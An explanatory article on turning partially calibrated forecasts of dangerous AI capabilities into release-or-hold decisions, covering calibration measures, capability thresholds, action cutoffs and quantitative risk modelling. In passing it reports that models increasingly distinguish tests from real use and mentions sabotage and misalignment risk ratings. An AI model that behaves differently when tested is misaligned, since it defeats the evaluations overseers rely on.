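# Acting on partially calibrated forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities

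## Calibrated forecasts, capability thresholds and the cost of a wrong decision

In statistics and machine learning, a forecast is a probability stated before anyone knows the outcome, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, or a list of probabilities for rain, snow and dry weather. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that events forecast at 5% happen 5% of the time. If forecasts are fully calibrated, the simplest policy is to act as if each one were the true probability, and no other policy based on the forecasts alone does better. But forecasts are rarely fully calibrated when there are several possible outcomes, and the weaker forms of calibration that forecasters can achieve do not generally guarantee that this policy is best.

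Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, face the same difficulty. Before releasing a new model, a developer has to judge whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon or could break into well-defended computer systems on its own. The judgement is uncertain, and missing a dangerous capability is far worse than raising a false alarm.

### Calibration, calibration error and sharpness

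Rain is the standard example. Take all the days on which a forecaster gave a 60% chance of rain. Full calibration requires rain on exactly 60% of them, and a match of the same kind for every other number the forecaster uses. In symbols,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X) = v] = v \quad \text{for every forecast } v,$$

where $X$ is what the forecaster knows about the day, $f(X)$ is the forecast, and $Y$ is 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, so that the expected value of $Y$ is just the frequency of rain. When there are several possible outcomes, $v$ becomes a list of probabilities and the frequencies have to match the whole list at once. That is a much harder demand, because there are so many possible lists.

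Calibration is a property of groups of cases and has no meaning for a single case. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that one calibrated forecaster can give a 60% chance of rain tomorrow while another gives 30%, because the two sort the days into different groups. Calibration across a whole population also does not ensure calibration for a particular kind of case. In their example, a predictor of disease risk is calibrated overall but wrong for the few patients with a certain medical history.

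Real forecasters are not perfectly calibrated, and their calibration error is the gap between the forecast probability and the actual frequency. Two common measures summarize these gaps as a single number. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on 90 days, and it rains on nine of them. On another ten days the forecast is 80%, and it rains on four. The 10% forecasts are exactly right, and the 80% forecasts are 40 percentage points too high. The expected calibration error weights each gap by its share of the cases, which gives 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, 0.4.

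Since forecasts can take any value between 0 and 1, few of them repeat exactly, and analysts put similar forecasts together in bins. If bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ forecasts, with average forecast $\bar f_m$ and actual frequency $\bar y_m$, then

$$\text{expected error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,|\bar y_m - \bar f_m|, \qquad \text{maximum error} = \max_m |\bar y_m - \bar f_m|.$$

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, used these measures on image and text classifiers, where the forecast is the network's confidence in the label it has picked. They found that a 110-layer network was more accurate than an older 5-layer one but much worse calibrated, with confidence well above its accuracy. They suggest using the maximum error for high-risk uses. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, explains that an average can hide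 large errors. In the rain example, an expected error of 0.04 looks small but would mislead anyone who cares mainly about the ten days with a high forecast.

Calibration alone is also easy to achieve. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) describes a place where rainy and dry days alternate. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, while another gives 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only the first helps anyone predict which days will be rainy. The Brier score, which is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, is 0 for the first forecaster and 0.25 for the second. Foster and Hart also consider forecasts of 75% on the rainy days and 25% on the dry ones. These are miscalibrated, but they distinguish rainy days from dry ones perfectly, so anyone who checked the record could correct the 75% to 100% and the 25% to 0%.

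The constant forecaster lacks sharpness. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define sharpness as the concentration of the forecasts, which depends only on the forecasts and not on the outcomes. For a yes-or-no event, it is how much forecasts vary from case to case instead of repeating the overall average. They recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, and meteorologists still judge forecasts that way, as in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026). Forecasts about AI could easily have the same weakness. If 2% of new models had some dangerous ability, a forecaster who gave 2% for every model would be perfectly calibrated but could never tell a developer which model to worry about.

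### Dangerous capabilities and their thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what a model can do, or help a person do, in a field where misuse could cause severe harm. In biology, evaluators may compare a model's answers to long questions with experts' answers, or run an uplift trial, which measures how much better novices do at a task when they have access to the model. In cybersecurity, evaluators test whether the model can find and exploit software flaws.

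Developers compare the results with capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy demands stronger safeguards. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. OpenAI's policy, as it stood in December 2025, supplies an example from each field:

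- A model reaches the "High" biological and chemical threshold if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat.
- A model reaches the "High" cybersecurity threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for instance by automating a whole attack against a reasonably well-defended target.

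OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the "High" level until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the next level, "Critical", safeguards must be in place even during development. A full forecast for a new model would therefore give three probabilities (below High, High, Critical), so the relevant kind of calibration is the harder one that covers several outcomes.

A developer has to decide before it knows whether its model has crossed a capability threshold. The biological threshold describes what novices could achieve in the real world with the model's help, and evaluators can't safely test this by letting novices try to build a weapon. They use proxies such as exam questions and laboratory tasks, then judge what the results imply about real-world capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2026), several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards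 because testing "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices. The same report warns that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, places both models above the threshold for helping someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but below the next threshold, for replacing the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company holds this judgement "with some uncertainty", but still released Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards it had used for the previous version.

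Waiting for certainty is itself a decision to hold the model, and caution has downsides. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the safeguards conservatively, so queries on some topics went to a less capable model. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average and that some of the affected requests were harmless. Two months later, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*).

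### Release or hold

Suppose a developer has a finished model and can either release it now with ordinary safeguards or hold it until stronger ones are ready. Holding it incurs a loss of 1, whatever the model can do. Releasing it incurs a loss of 100 if the model has the dangerous capability and no loss if it doesn't.

| | Model lacks the capability | Model has the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0 | 100 |
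| Hold | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are invented, and the choice is simpler than the ones real companies face. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, describes one underlying model that is available to everyone with strong safeguards and to approved organisations with fewer. But two options are enough to show how a probability leads to an action.

Let $p$ be the probability that the model has the capability. Releasing then has an expected cost of $100p$, and holding costs 1. The two are equal when $p = 1/100$. Above 1% the developer should hold, and below 1% it should release. More generally, if holding costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$, the developer should hold when

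$$p > \frac{C}{L}.$$

This probability, at which the better action changes, is the action cutoff.

Meteorologists have used the rule since the 1950s. Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues (2021), in *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather*, trace it to a 1952 paper by Thompson and apply it to tornado warnings. A firm that shuts down pays $C$ whether or not the tornado comes, and a firm that carries on loses $L$ if it does. They surveyed nearly 500 firms around Dallas and Fort Worth and used the rule to infer how much firms stood to lose. Responding to a warning cost the average firm about $12,930, so they inferred that a firm that first acts at a 25% chance of a tornado has about four times that, $51,722, to lose. The same inference works for AI developers. A company that holds a model only when the probability of a dangerous capability passes 10% is treating a wrong release as ten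 times as bad as a delay, even if its policy describes the stakes differently.

The cutoff can also be calculated from the losses caused by the two possible mistakes. In Gopalan and Hu's version, carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9. The cutoff is the loss from the needless precaution divided by the sum of the two losses, 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9), or 10%. In the release-or-hold example, a needless hold loses 1 and a wrong release loses 99 more than holding would have, so the cutoff is 1/(1 + 99), again 1%. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) analyse an airline's decision to cancel a flight in the same way in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*

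Since only the ratio of the costs matters, the cutoff can move a long way without any change in the model.

| Situation | Cost of holding | Loss that holding prevents | Action cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Delay is more expensive | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Misuse would do more harm | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Stronger safeguards stop only half the harm | 1 | 50 | 2% |

The last row follows an extension that Howard and colleagues credit to Murphy, who in 1976 allowed for protection that reduces a loss without eliminating it. If a capable model will do 50 units of harm even with the better safeguards, holding prevents only the other 50, so the case for holding is weaker. Poor safeguards therefore raise the cutoff for this choice, but they also strengthen the case for a third option, never releasing the model.

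A low cutoff, here 1%, changes which forecast errors matter. Suppose that, among models with a forecast of 0.9%, the true frequency of the capability is 3%. The developer releases at an expected cost of 3, when holding would have cost 1. If the forecast is instead 3% and the true frequency 0.9%, the developer holds at a cost of 1, when releasing would have cost 0.9 on average. The two errors are the same size, but the first adds 2 to the expected cost and the second adds only 0.1. A forecast of 60% where the true frequency is 20% adds nothing, since holding is the right decision at either number. So neither the expected nor the maximum calibration error tells this developer quite what it needs to know. It needs some assurance that the true frequency isn't well above 1% among models with forecasts just under 1%.

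The forecasting literature often uses "decision threshold" for what is called the action cutoff here, which can be confused with a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. The action cutoff is a probability that depends on the losses from the two possible mistakes. A rival's product launch might make delay more expensive and raise the cutoff from 1% to 5% without changing the capability threshold. A model can also be over the capability threshold while its forecast probability is under the action cutoff, in which case the developer releases it and incurs the loss of 100.

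### The question and four answers

The calculations above treat $p$ as the true probability, but a developer has only a forecast. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that forecasters can feasibly guarantee full calibration only for very simple outcomes. For more complex outcomes, they must usually settle for partial calibration, which means that errors average out only over certain groups of forecasts. Can a developer still decide what to do by comparing such a forecast with its action cutoff? And are the probabilities that evaluators and forecasters give for frontier models even partially calibrated?

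One position is that the developer should act as if the forecasts were correct, holding the model when the stated probability is above the cutoff and releasing it when it is below. A more cautious position is the worst-case rule, which Kiyani and colleagues work out in detail. Under this rule, the developer chooses the policy with the best expected result under the least favourable truth that the calibration guarantee allows. A third position is to keep the simple rule but require decision calibration, which means that the forecasts' errors average out within each group of forecasts that leads to the same action. The last position is to decide without probabilities. Microsoft leans this way in its policy, preferring qualitative capability thresholds for their flexibility while the understanding of frontier risks is still "nascent and evolving".

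## What capability evaluations report: verdicts, success rates and probabilities

The release-or-hold rule requires one number, the probability that a finished model has the dangerous capability. Developers rarely publish it. They publish test scores, followed by a verbal judgement such as "we could not rule out" the capability. Most of the probabilities that appear in discussions of AI risk are about something else, and using one of those in the rule can reverse the decision.

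### Four quantities that look alike

A model's success rate is the share of test tasks that it completes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate of 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. METR reports a similar measure in units of time, which is how long a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Evaluators see at once whether the model finished a task, and they can run the test again, at least while they still have tasks that are hard enough. Only five of the 228 tasks METR used to test Claude Mythos Preview would take a person 16 hours or longer, and The Decoder reports that METR gives no precise estimates for models beyond that point.

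A 55% success rate does not mean a 55% chance that the model is dangerous. The exercises may be much easier than a real attack, in which case even a 100% success rate would be weak evidence of danger. Or they may be harder than the part of an attack where criminals need help.

In the release-or-hold example, $p$ is the probability that a model is above a capability threshold. The outcome is whether the model can do what the threshold describes. The first biological threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. Evaluators can only study such help through safe substitutes for the real tasks, and even with perfect data from an uplift trial, two evaluators could disagree about how much help is significant.

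The probability of harm after release depends on more than the model. Someone has to try to misuse it, get past the safeguards and then succeed. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues that separates these parts:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse}).$$

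If the three probabilities are 50%, 2% and 10%, the developer should compare the 50% with the 1% action cutoff and hold the model. The cutoff applies to the probability of the capability because the loss of 100 in the example is the average loss from a capable model, which already accounts for the chance of misuse. A developer who instead compared the cutoff with the probability of harm, which is 0.1%, would make a bad mistake by releasing the model.

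Harm can at least be observed, though often late and only in part. Attackers publish little about their methods and victims of cyber attacks often keep quiet, as Murray and colleagues found when they looked for data. Investigators would also have to work out what the attacker could have done without the model. Harm also depends on whether the safeguards are running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse did not cover the contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026. That raised the risk of harm without changing what the models could do.

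Finally, a forecaster can give the probability that some future model will cross a capability threshold by a certain date. The blog post *AI and Biological Risk*, for example, predicts that AI will be able to support experts in developing novel biological weapons by late 2026, and novices by early 2028. In practice, people would usually judge such a forecast by whether a developer announces that a model has crossed the threshold. Anyone can check the announcement, but it records the developer's verdict, not the capability. If developers announce early as a precaution, a forecaster could be perfectly calibrated about announcements and still be wrong about what the models can do.

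| Quantity | What would count as the outcome | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on test tasks | The model completes the task or fails | The evaluator, at once |
| Probability that a model is above a capability threshold | The model can or cannot do what the threshold describes | Nobody directly; evaluators infer it from substitutes |
| Probability of harm after release | Damage that would not have happened without the model | Victims and investigators, late and incompletely |
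| Probability that a future model crosses by a given date | A developer's announcement before that date | Anyone, if an announcement is enough |

Forecasters can therefore collect many resolved cases for test scores and announcements. But the release decision depends on the probability that the model is above the threshold, and there are hardly any resolved cases for that.

### Verdicts in words

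Anthropic writes in its policy that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks for "a strong argument" that the risk is low, rather than a probability, and does not specify how strong the argument must be. The threshold for sabotage by the AI system itself is already worded as a possibility. It covers widely relied-upon systems for which it is "plausible" that they could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

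AI developers have strengthened safeguards or slowed releases because they could not rule out dangerous capabilities. Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution when it released the model in May 2025, because better test results meant the company "could no longer confidently rule out" meaningful help to people with basic scientific training. That July, OpenAI similarly applied the safeguards for its "High" level to ChatGPT Agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra, then its next model, because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

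"Cannot rule out" gives only a lower bound on the probability. If a developer's action cutoff is 1%, the phrase presumably means that $p$ could be 2% or 60%. The developer would make the same decision in either case, so it loses nothing by being vague. But nobody can check whether the phrase is calibrated, and it is no longer enough to decide on if the losses from delay grow fivefold and the cutoff rises to 5%, because the developer should then release at 2% and hold at 60%.

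Google DeepMind's framework sets an alert level below each of its capability thresholds, which it calls Critical Capability Levels, so that a model should trigger the alert before it has the capability. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert level for help with cyber attacks, but Google judged that it was still short of the capability threshold. Such an alert is a rough forecast about the next model, without a stated probability.

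The evidence behind the verdicts has become weaker as models have improved. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased system, "Model 2", than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities" (quoted by Axios). A test that every new model passes gives the same evidence about each one, so a probability based on it would lack sharpness. In biological research, according to another Anthropic report quoted by the radio station WDBO, 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4 were "well below the threshold" for helping sophisticated users with dangerous work, but the evidence for current models is "no longer certain".

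Anthropic also gives its overall risk ratings in words. The Next Web notes that the August report raised the rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". Readers can see that Anthropic now rates the risk higher, but they can't compare the rating with an action cutoff without knowing whether "low" is above or below 1%.

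When tests can't settle whether a model has a capability, a developer can ask its own researchers. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report used staff surveys as evidence on whether its models could automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agrees that the risk was very low, but finds the evidence inadequate to establish it. The review criticises the survey's framing, its sample size and the answers it allowed, and cites earlier METR research on how difficult it is to get calibrated responses to such questions. METR also thinks Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

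### A threshold met by expectation

Research speed should be easier to evaluate than biological capability, because progress can be measured and checking it doesn't require building a weapon. Anthropic's policy gives two ways to meet its threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress that it would see without significant help from AI. The new rate must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

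Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' gains in one year. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times the computing power and algorithms that are three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate therefore has to bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), rather than an 18-fold one (2 × 9).

In its August risk report, which covered models up to July 15, 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR saw the private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. METR agrees that catastrophic risks from those models were low, but thinks it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the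 relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

METR also published a wider study of research speed at the company that day. It estimated that progress was roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR researcher Ajeya Cotra read the study and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the line. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

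Anthropic's statements changed within days. Zinner traces them through successive versions of its S-1, the prospectus a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. On November 2, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it did not consider that model to have met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". On November 10, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

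The last two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading. There is good reason to let expectation count, because much of the evidence, as Anthropic put it in the filing, "is derived from lagging indicators". By the time test scores show that research has sped up, the faster research has already happened. But the change also replaces a judgement about the present with a forecast, and Anthropic published this one without a probability, a date, the models it had in mind or the amount of acceleration it expected, so nobody outside the company can score it later. Anthropic could at least check its own numerical forecasts for a future model, which METR saw but could not publish.

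The July dispute is the more instructive part about calibration. The threshold is partly numerical and the evaluators had exceptional access, yet almost four months later the researchers closest to the data still could not say for certain whether the models had crossed it. If this case can't be resolved, a biological one is unlikely to be. The dispute also matters less for a decision than it appears to, because someone who leans towards "not crossed" might still give a 40% chance that the models had crossed, which is far above an action cutoff of 1% or even 10%. A yes-or-no verdict hides this, since 40% and 0.4% would both be reported as "not crossed".

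Meeting the threshold calls for the measures in Anthropic's own plans, which include ambitious security research, logs of all critical development activity and systematic checks on its models' behaviour, but it does not oblige the company to stop a release. The policy also lists more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two mistakes therefore have different consequences here than in the release-or-hold example, and the cutoff would have to be recalculated.

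### What the EU Code asks developers to forecast

European rules come closer to requiring forecasts. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers four kinds of systemic risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers who sign must define risk tiers, mainly in terms of capabilities, and describe the safeguards each tier requires.

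Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other companies. Signatories must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. For the model being assessed, they must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may do so in numbers, words or both.

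An estimate such as "between early 2027 and mid-2028" can't be checked for calibration unless the developer also gives the probability that the date falls in that range. If the probability given is 80%, then across many such estimates, about 80% of the ranges should contain the date on which a model exceeds the tier. The Code allows developers to include this probability but doesn't require it.

### From benchmark scores to expected damage

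SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has tried to supply the missing numbers. In two papers from December 2025, it argues that capability thresholds are not enough because they measure a source of risk rather than the risk itself. A developer that knows only which side of a threshold its model is on can't tell how much its safeguards reduce the risk, or whether they reduce it enough. Aircraft makers, by contrast, have a numerical target, because US regulators require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours.

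The method has six steps, which Murray and colleagues carried out for cyber attacks.

1. Choose the scenarios. They combined types of attacker, target and method of attack, and kept nine combinations, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.
2. Break each scenario into factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does.
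3. Estimate every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help, from threat reports, past cases and an expert's review.
4. Pick indicators of AI capability. They used Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them, and took the hardest task that a model can solve as the measure of its ability.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task.
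6. Combine the answers by simulation. The computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range and multiplies them, many times over. The result is a distribution of yearly damage.

In symbols, the damage in one scenario is

$$\text{yearly damage} = N \times A \times P \times D,$$

for attackers, attempts per attacker, probability of success and damage per success. The probability $P$ is itself a product, because an attack has several stages and all of them must work. With three stages that each succeed half the time, $P$ is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. If AI raises each stage to 60%, $P$ becomes 21.6%, an increase of almost three quarters. The same multiplication applies to errors, so an expert who is slightly too high on every stage ends up far too high on the whole.

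Getting the estimates takes a lot of work. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They considered a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and each expert made 50 estimates, one for each of five benchmark tasks under each of ten factors. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay in that range. The experts then discussed their answers in a workshop led by experienced forecasters and made a second round of estimates.

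Because this would have taken too long for all nine scenarios, the researchers also simulated experts by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional personas and asking it for the same kinds of estimate. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. As a result, the human experts' estimate of the overall increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the model's.

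A gap of that size can change a developer's decision. Suppose that delaying a model's release by a year would cost $100 million. The developer should go ahead if the release would add $20 million to yearly damage, but wait if it would add $200 million. (These figures are invented and leave out all harms that are hard to price.) An advantage of this method is that it doesn't need a probability that the model is above a threshold. But it needs the expected damage to be about right, and that depends most on the quantities, where human and simulated experts disagree most.

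Even if the two groups agreed, neither would necessarily be calibrated. Murray and colleagues tested whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied by expert from 0.08 to 0.8. The researchers note that this measures consistency with the group, and that all the experts might be far from the truth. They had no record of actual AI-assisted damage to compare with the estimates.

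Some of the results look like artifacts of the method. Estimated risk was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without it in seven of the nine scenarios, but lower for espionage by states and ransomware against large companies. The researchers suspect the two estimates were lower because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and because they gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average by cutting off the rare, very costly cases that matter most for a decision about catastrophic risk.

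The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so the estimates leave out a developer's own safeguards. The estimates describe the systems of a year ago, and today's are much stronger. The paper's second setting, in which AI can solve every benchmark task, is probably a better guide to current systems, but the human experts were least certain about that setting. Murray and colleagues present the figures as illustrations and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They published them so that experts can see where they disagree, and because a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage is much easier to prove wrong than a forecast of "significant" harm.

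## The case for acting on calibrated forecasts as if they were correct

Suppose that a developer had a fully calibrated forecast for every finished model. It could then compare each forecast with its cutoff for action and ignore how the forecaster arrived at it. No other rule for turning the same forecasts into decisions would have a lower average loss, however large the losses from a delay or a wrong release. The proof takes only a few lines, but the 1982 paper that later work on calibration usually cites proved a different result.

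### From Dawid to the guarantee

Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that coherent forecasters must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. Forecasters are coherent if their forecasts obey the laws of probability, so nobody can combine bets at those odds into a sure loss for them. In Dawid's example, a forecaster gives a probability of rain for tomorrow each day, knowing how all the earlier forecasts turned out. The forecaster must also be certain of being calibrated in the long run on any set of days picked by a rule that uses only what the forecaster knows at the time, such as all the days that follow a wet day.

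Dawid thought this was bad news for the theory of coherence, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, but a coherent forecaster has to assign zero probability to being miscalibrated, however bad their record looks. He explicitly set aside the problem of how to use another person's forecasts, apart from mentioning a common suggestion that if it rains on only 20% of the days with a 30% forecast, the user should perhaps read a 30% forecast as 20%.

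Even a forecaster's confidence in their own calibration depends on feedback. Kadane and Lichtenstein found in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (1982) that a coherent forecaster who doesn't learn the outcomes expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable events only if those events seem independent. AI evaluators are in roughly this position, since they have hardly any resolved cases. Successive models are not independent either, because a proxy test that misleads evaluators about one model will probably mislead them about the next.

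Game theory connected calibration to decisions. In Foster and Vohra (1997), *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, two players play a game repeatedly. Each makes calibrated forecasts of the other's moves and plays whatever would be best if the forecast were correct. In the long run, neither player could have gained by consistently replacing one move with another, such as playing right every time they played left. This is because left was the best reply to the forecast in every round where a player chose it, so it was also the best reply to the average forecast over those rounds. Since the forecasts were calibrated, that average matches how often the opponent actually made each move in those rounds.

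This result covers swapping one action for another throughout, and the broader guarantee also covers policies that respond differently to each forecast. Kiyani and colleagues call this guarantee well known and credit the 1997 paper and several recent ones.

Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, explain why a guarantee of calibration is useful, using the example of a traveller who hears a rain forecast in a new city. Locals may know from experience how reliable the city's forecasts are, but the traveller doesn't. If the forecasts are calibrated, the traveller can act on them without knowing the city's forecasting record. A timid traveller can unpack an umbrella when the forecast chance of rain is above 20%, and a hardy one only when it is above 99%.

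A company can divide the work in the same way, with one team making forecasts and another that knows the costs making decisions. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose old forecasting model was miscalibrated, so its buyers had learned to order more than the forecasts indicated. When the retailer switched to a much more accurate and calibrated model, it lost money until the buyers stopped doing this.

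Separating forecasting from deciding would suit decisions about AI. Evaluators know a lot about models but little about the consequences of a delay, which a regulator may be able to weigh without understanding the tests. People who disagree about how bad a wrong release would be could still use the same forecast and choose their own cutoffs for acting on it.

### The proof and its four conditions

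Let $\ell(a, y)$ be the loss from action $a$, where $y$ is 1 if the model has the dangerous capability and 0 if it doesn't. Take all the models with the same forecast $v$. Under full calibration, a share $v$ of them have the capability, so the average loss from taking action $a$ on all of them is

$$(1-v)\,\ell(a,0) + v\,\ell(a,1).$$

If the forecasts are calibrated, an action's average loss over the group of cases with forecast $v$ equals the expected loss that a developer would calculate by treating $v$ as the true probability. The action that looks best in the calculation therefore has the lowest average loss in that group. A policy based on the forecasts alone can only choose an action, or a random mixture of actions, for each group, and a mixture can't beat the best action in it. So no such policy has a lower total loss than acting as if the forecasts were correct. The argument works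 for any losses, and for several possible outcomes if the whole list of probabilities is calibrated.

In the release-or-hold example, holding a model results in a loss of 1 and releasing a capable one results in a loss of 100. Suppose a forecaster has given fully calibrated forecasts for 1,000 models (the numbers are invented).

| Forecast | Models | Models with the capability | Cost of releasing all of them | Cost of holding all of them |
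|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500 | 1 | 100 | 500 |
| 0.5% | 400 | 2 | 200 | 400 |
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 500 | 100 |

With a cutoff of 1%, the developer releases the models in the top two rows and holds the rest, for a total cost of 400. Releasing every model would cost 800, and holding every model would cost 1,000. If a more cautious developer also held the models at 0.5%, the total would be 600. If a wrong release cost 1,000 instead of 100, the cutoff would fall to 0.1%, and a developer following the same rule would hold every model. That would again be the policy with the lowest total cost, and the forecaster wouldn't have to change the forecasts.

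The proof relies on four conditions:

- **The decision depends on the forecast alone.** Someone who knows more about a model than its forecast may be able to do better.
- **Expected cost is what matters.** The proof adds up average losses. It doesn't cover a developer that wants to limit its worst possible year, or one for which a second disaster would be much worse than the first.
- **Calibration is exact.** The share of capable models in each group is $v$, and not merely close to it.
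- **The new case comes from the same population as the old ones.** A frequency among past models is a guide to the next model only if the next model belongs with them.

Exactness matters more when the cutoff is low. Suppose the true frequency in a group is $q$ instead of $v$. The developer makes the wrong choice only if the cutoff lies between the two numbers, and the mistake adds a loss of at most $100\,|q - v|$ per model. The average extra loss is therefore at most 100 times the expected calibration error. An expected error of one percentage point would be excellent for a weather forecaster, but here it allows an extra loss of up to 1 per model, as much as the loss from holding every model. For the umbrella carrier described earlier, the same error adds a loss of at most 0.01, a tenth of the loss from a needless umbrella.

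### Calibration and regret

*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) strengthens the guarantee to an equivalence. It defines the regret of acting on forecasts as the amount a decision maker could have gained, with hindsight, by using the best rule for choosing actions from forecasts. Its starting point is that every decision problem has its own scoring rule, in which the penalty for a forecast is the loss from the action it leads to. In the release-or-hold example, a forecast of 0.5% has a penalty of 100 if the model is capable and 0 if it isn't, while a forecast of 5% has a penalty of 1 in both cases. These scoring rules are proper, meaning that the expected penalty is lowest when the forecast is the true probability.

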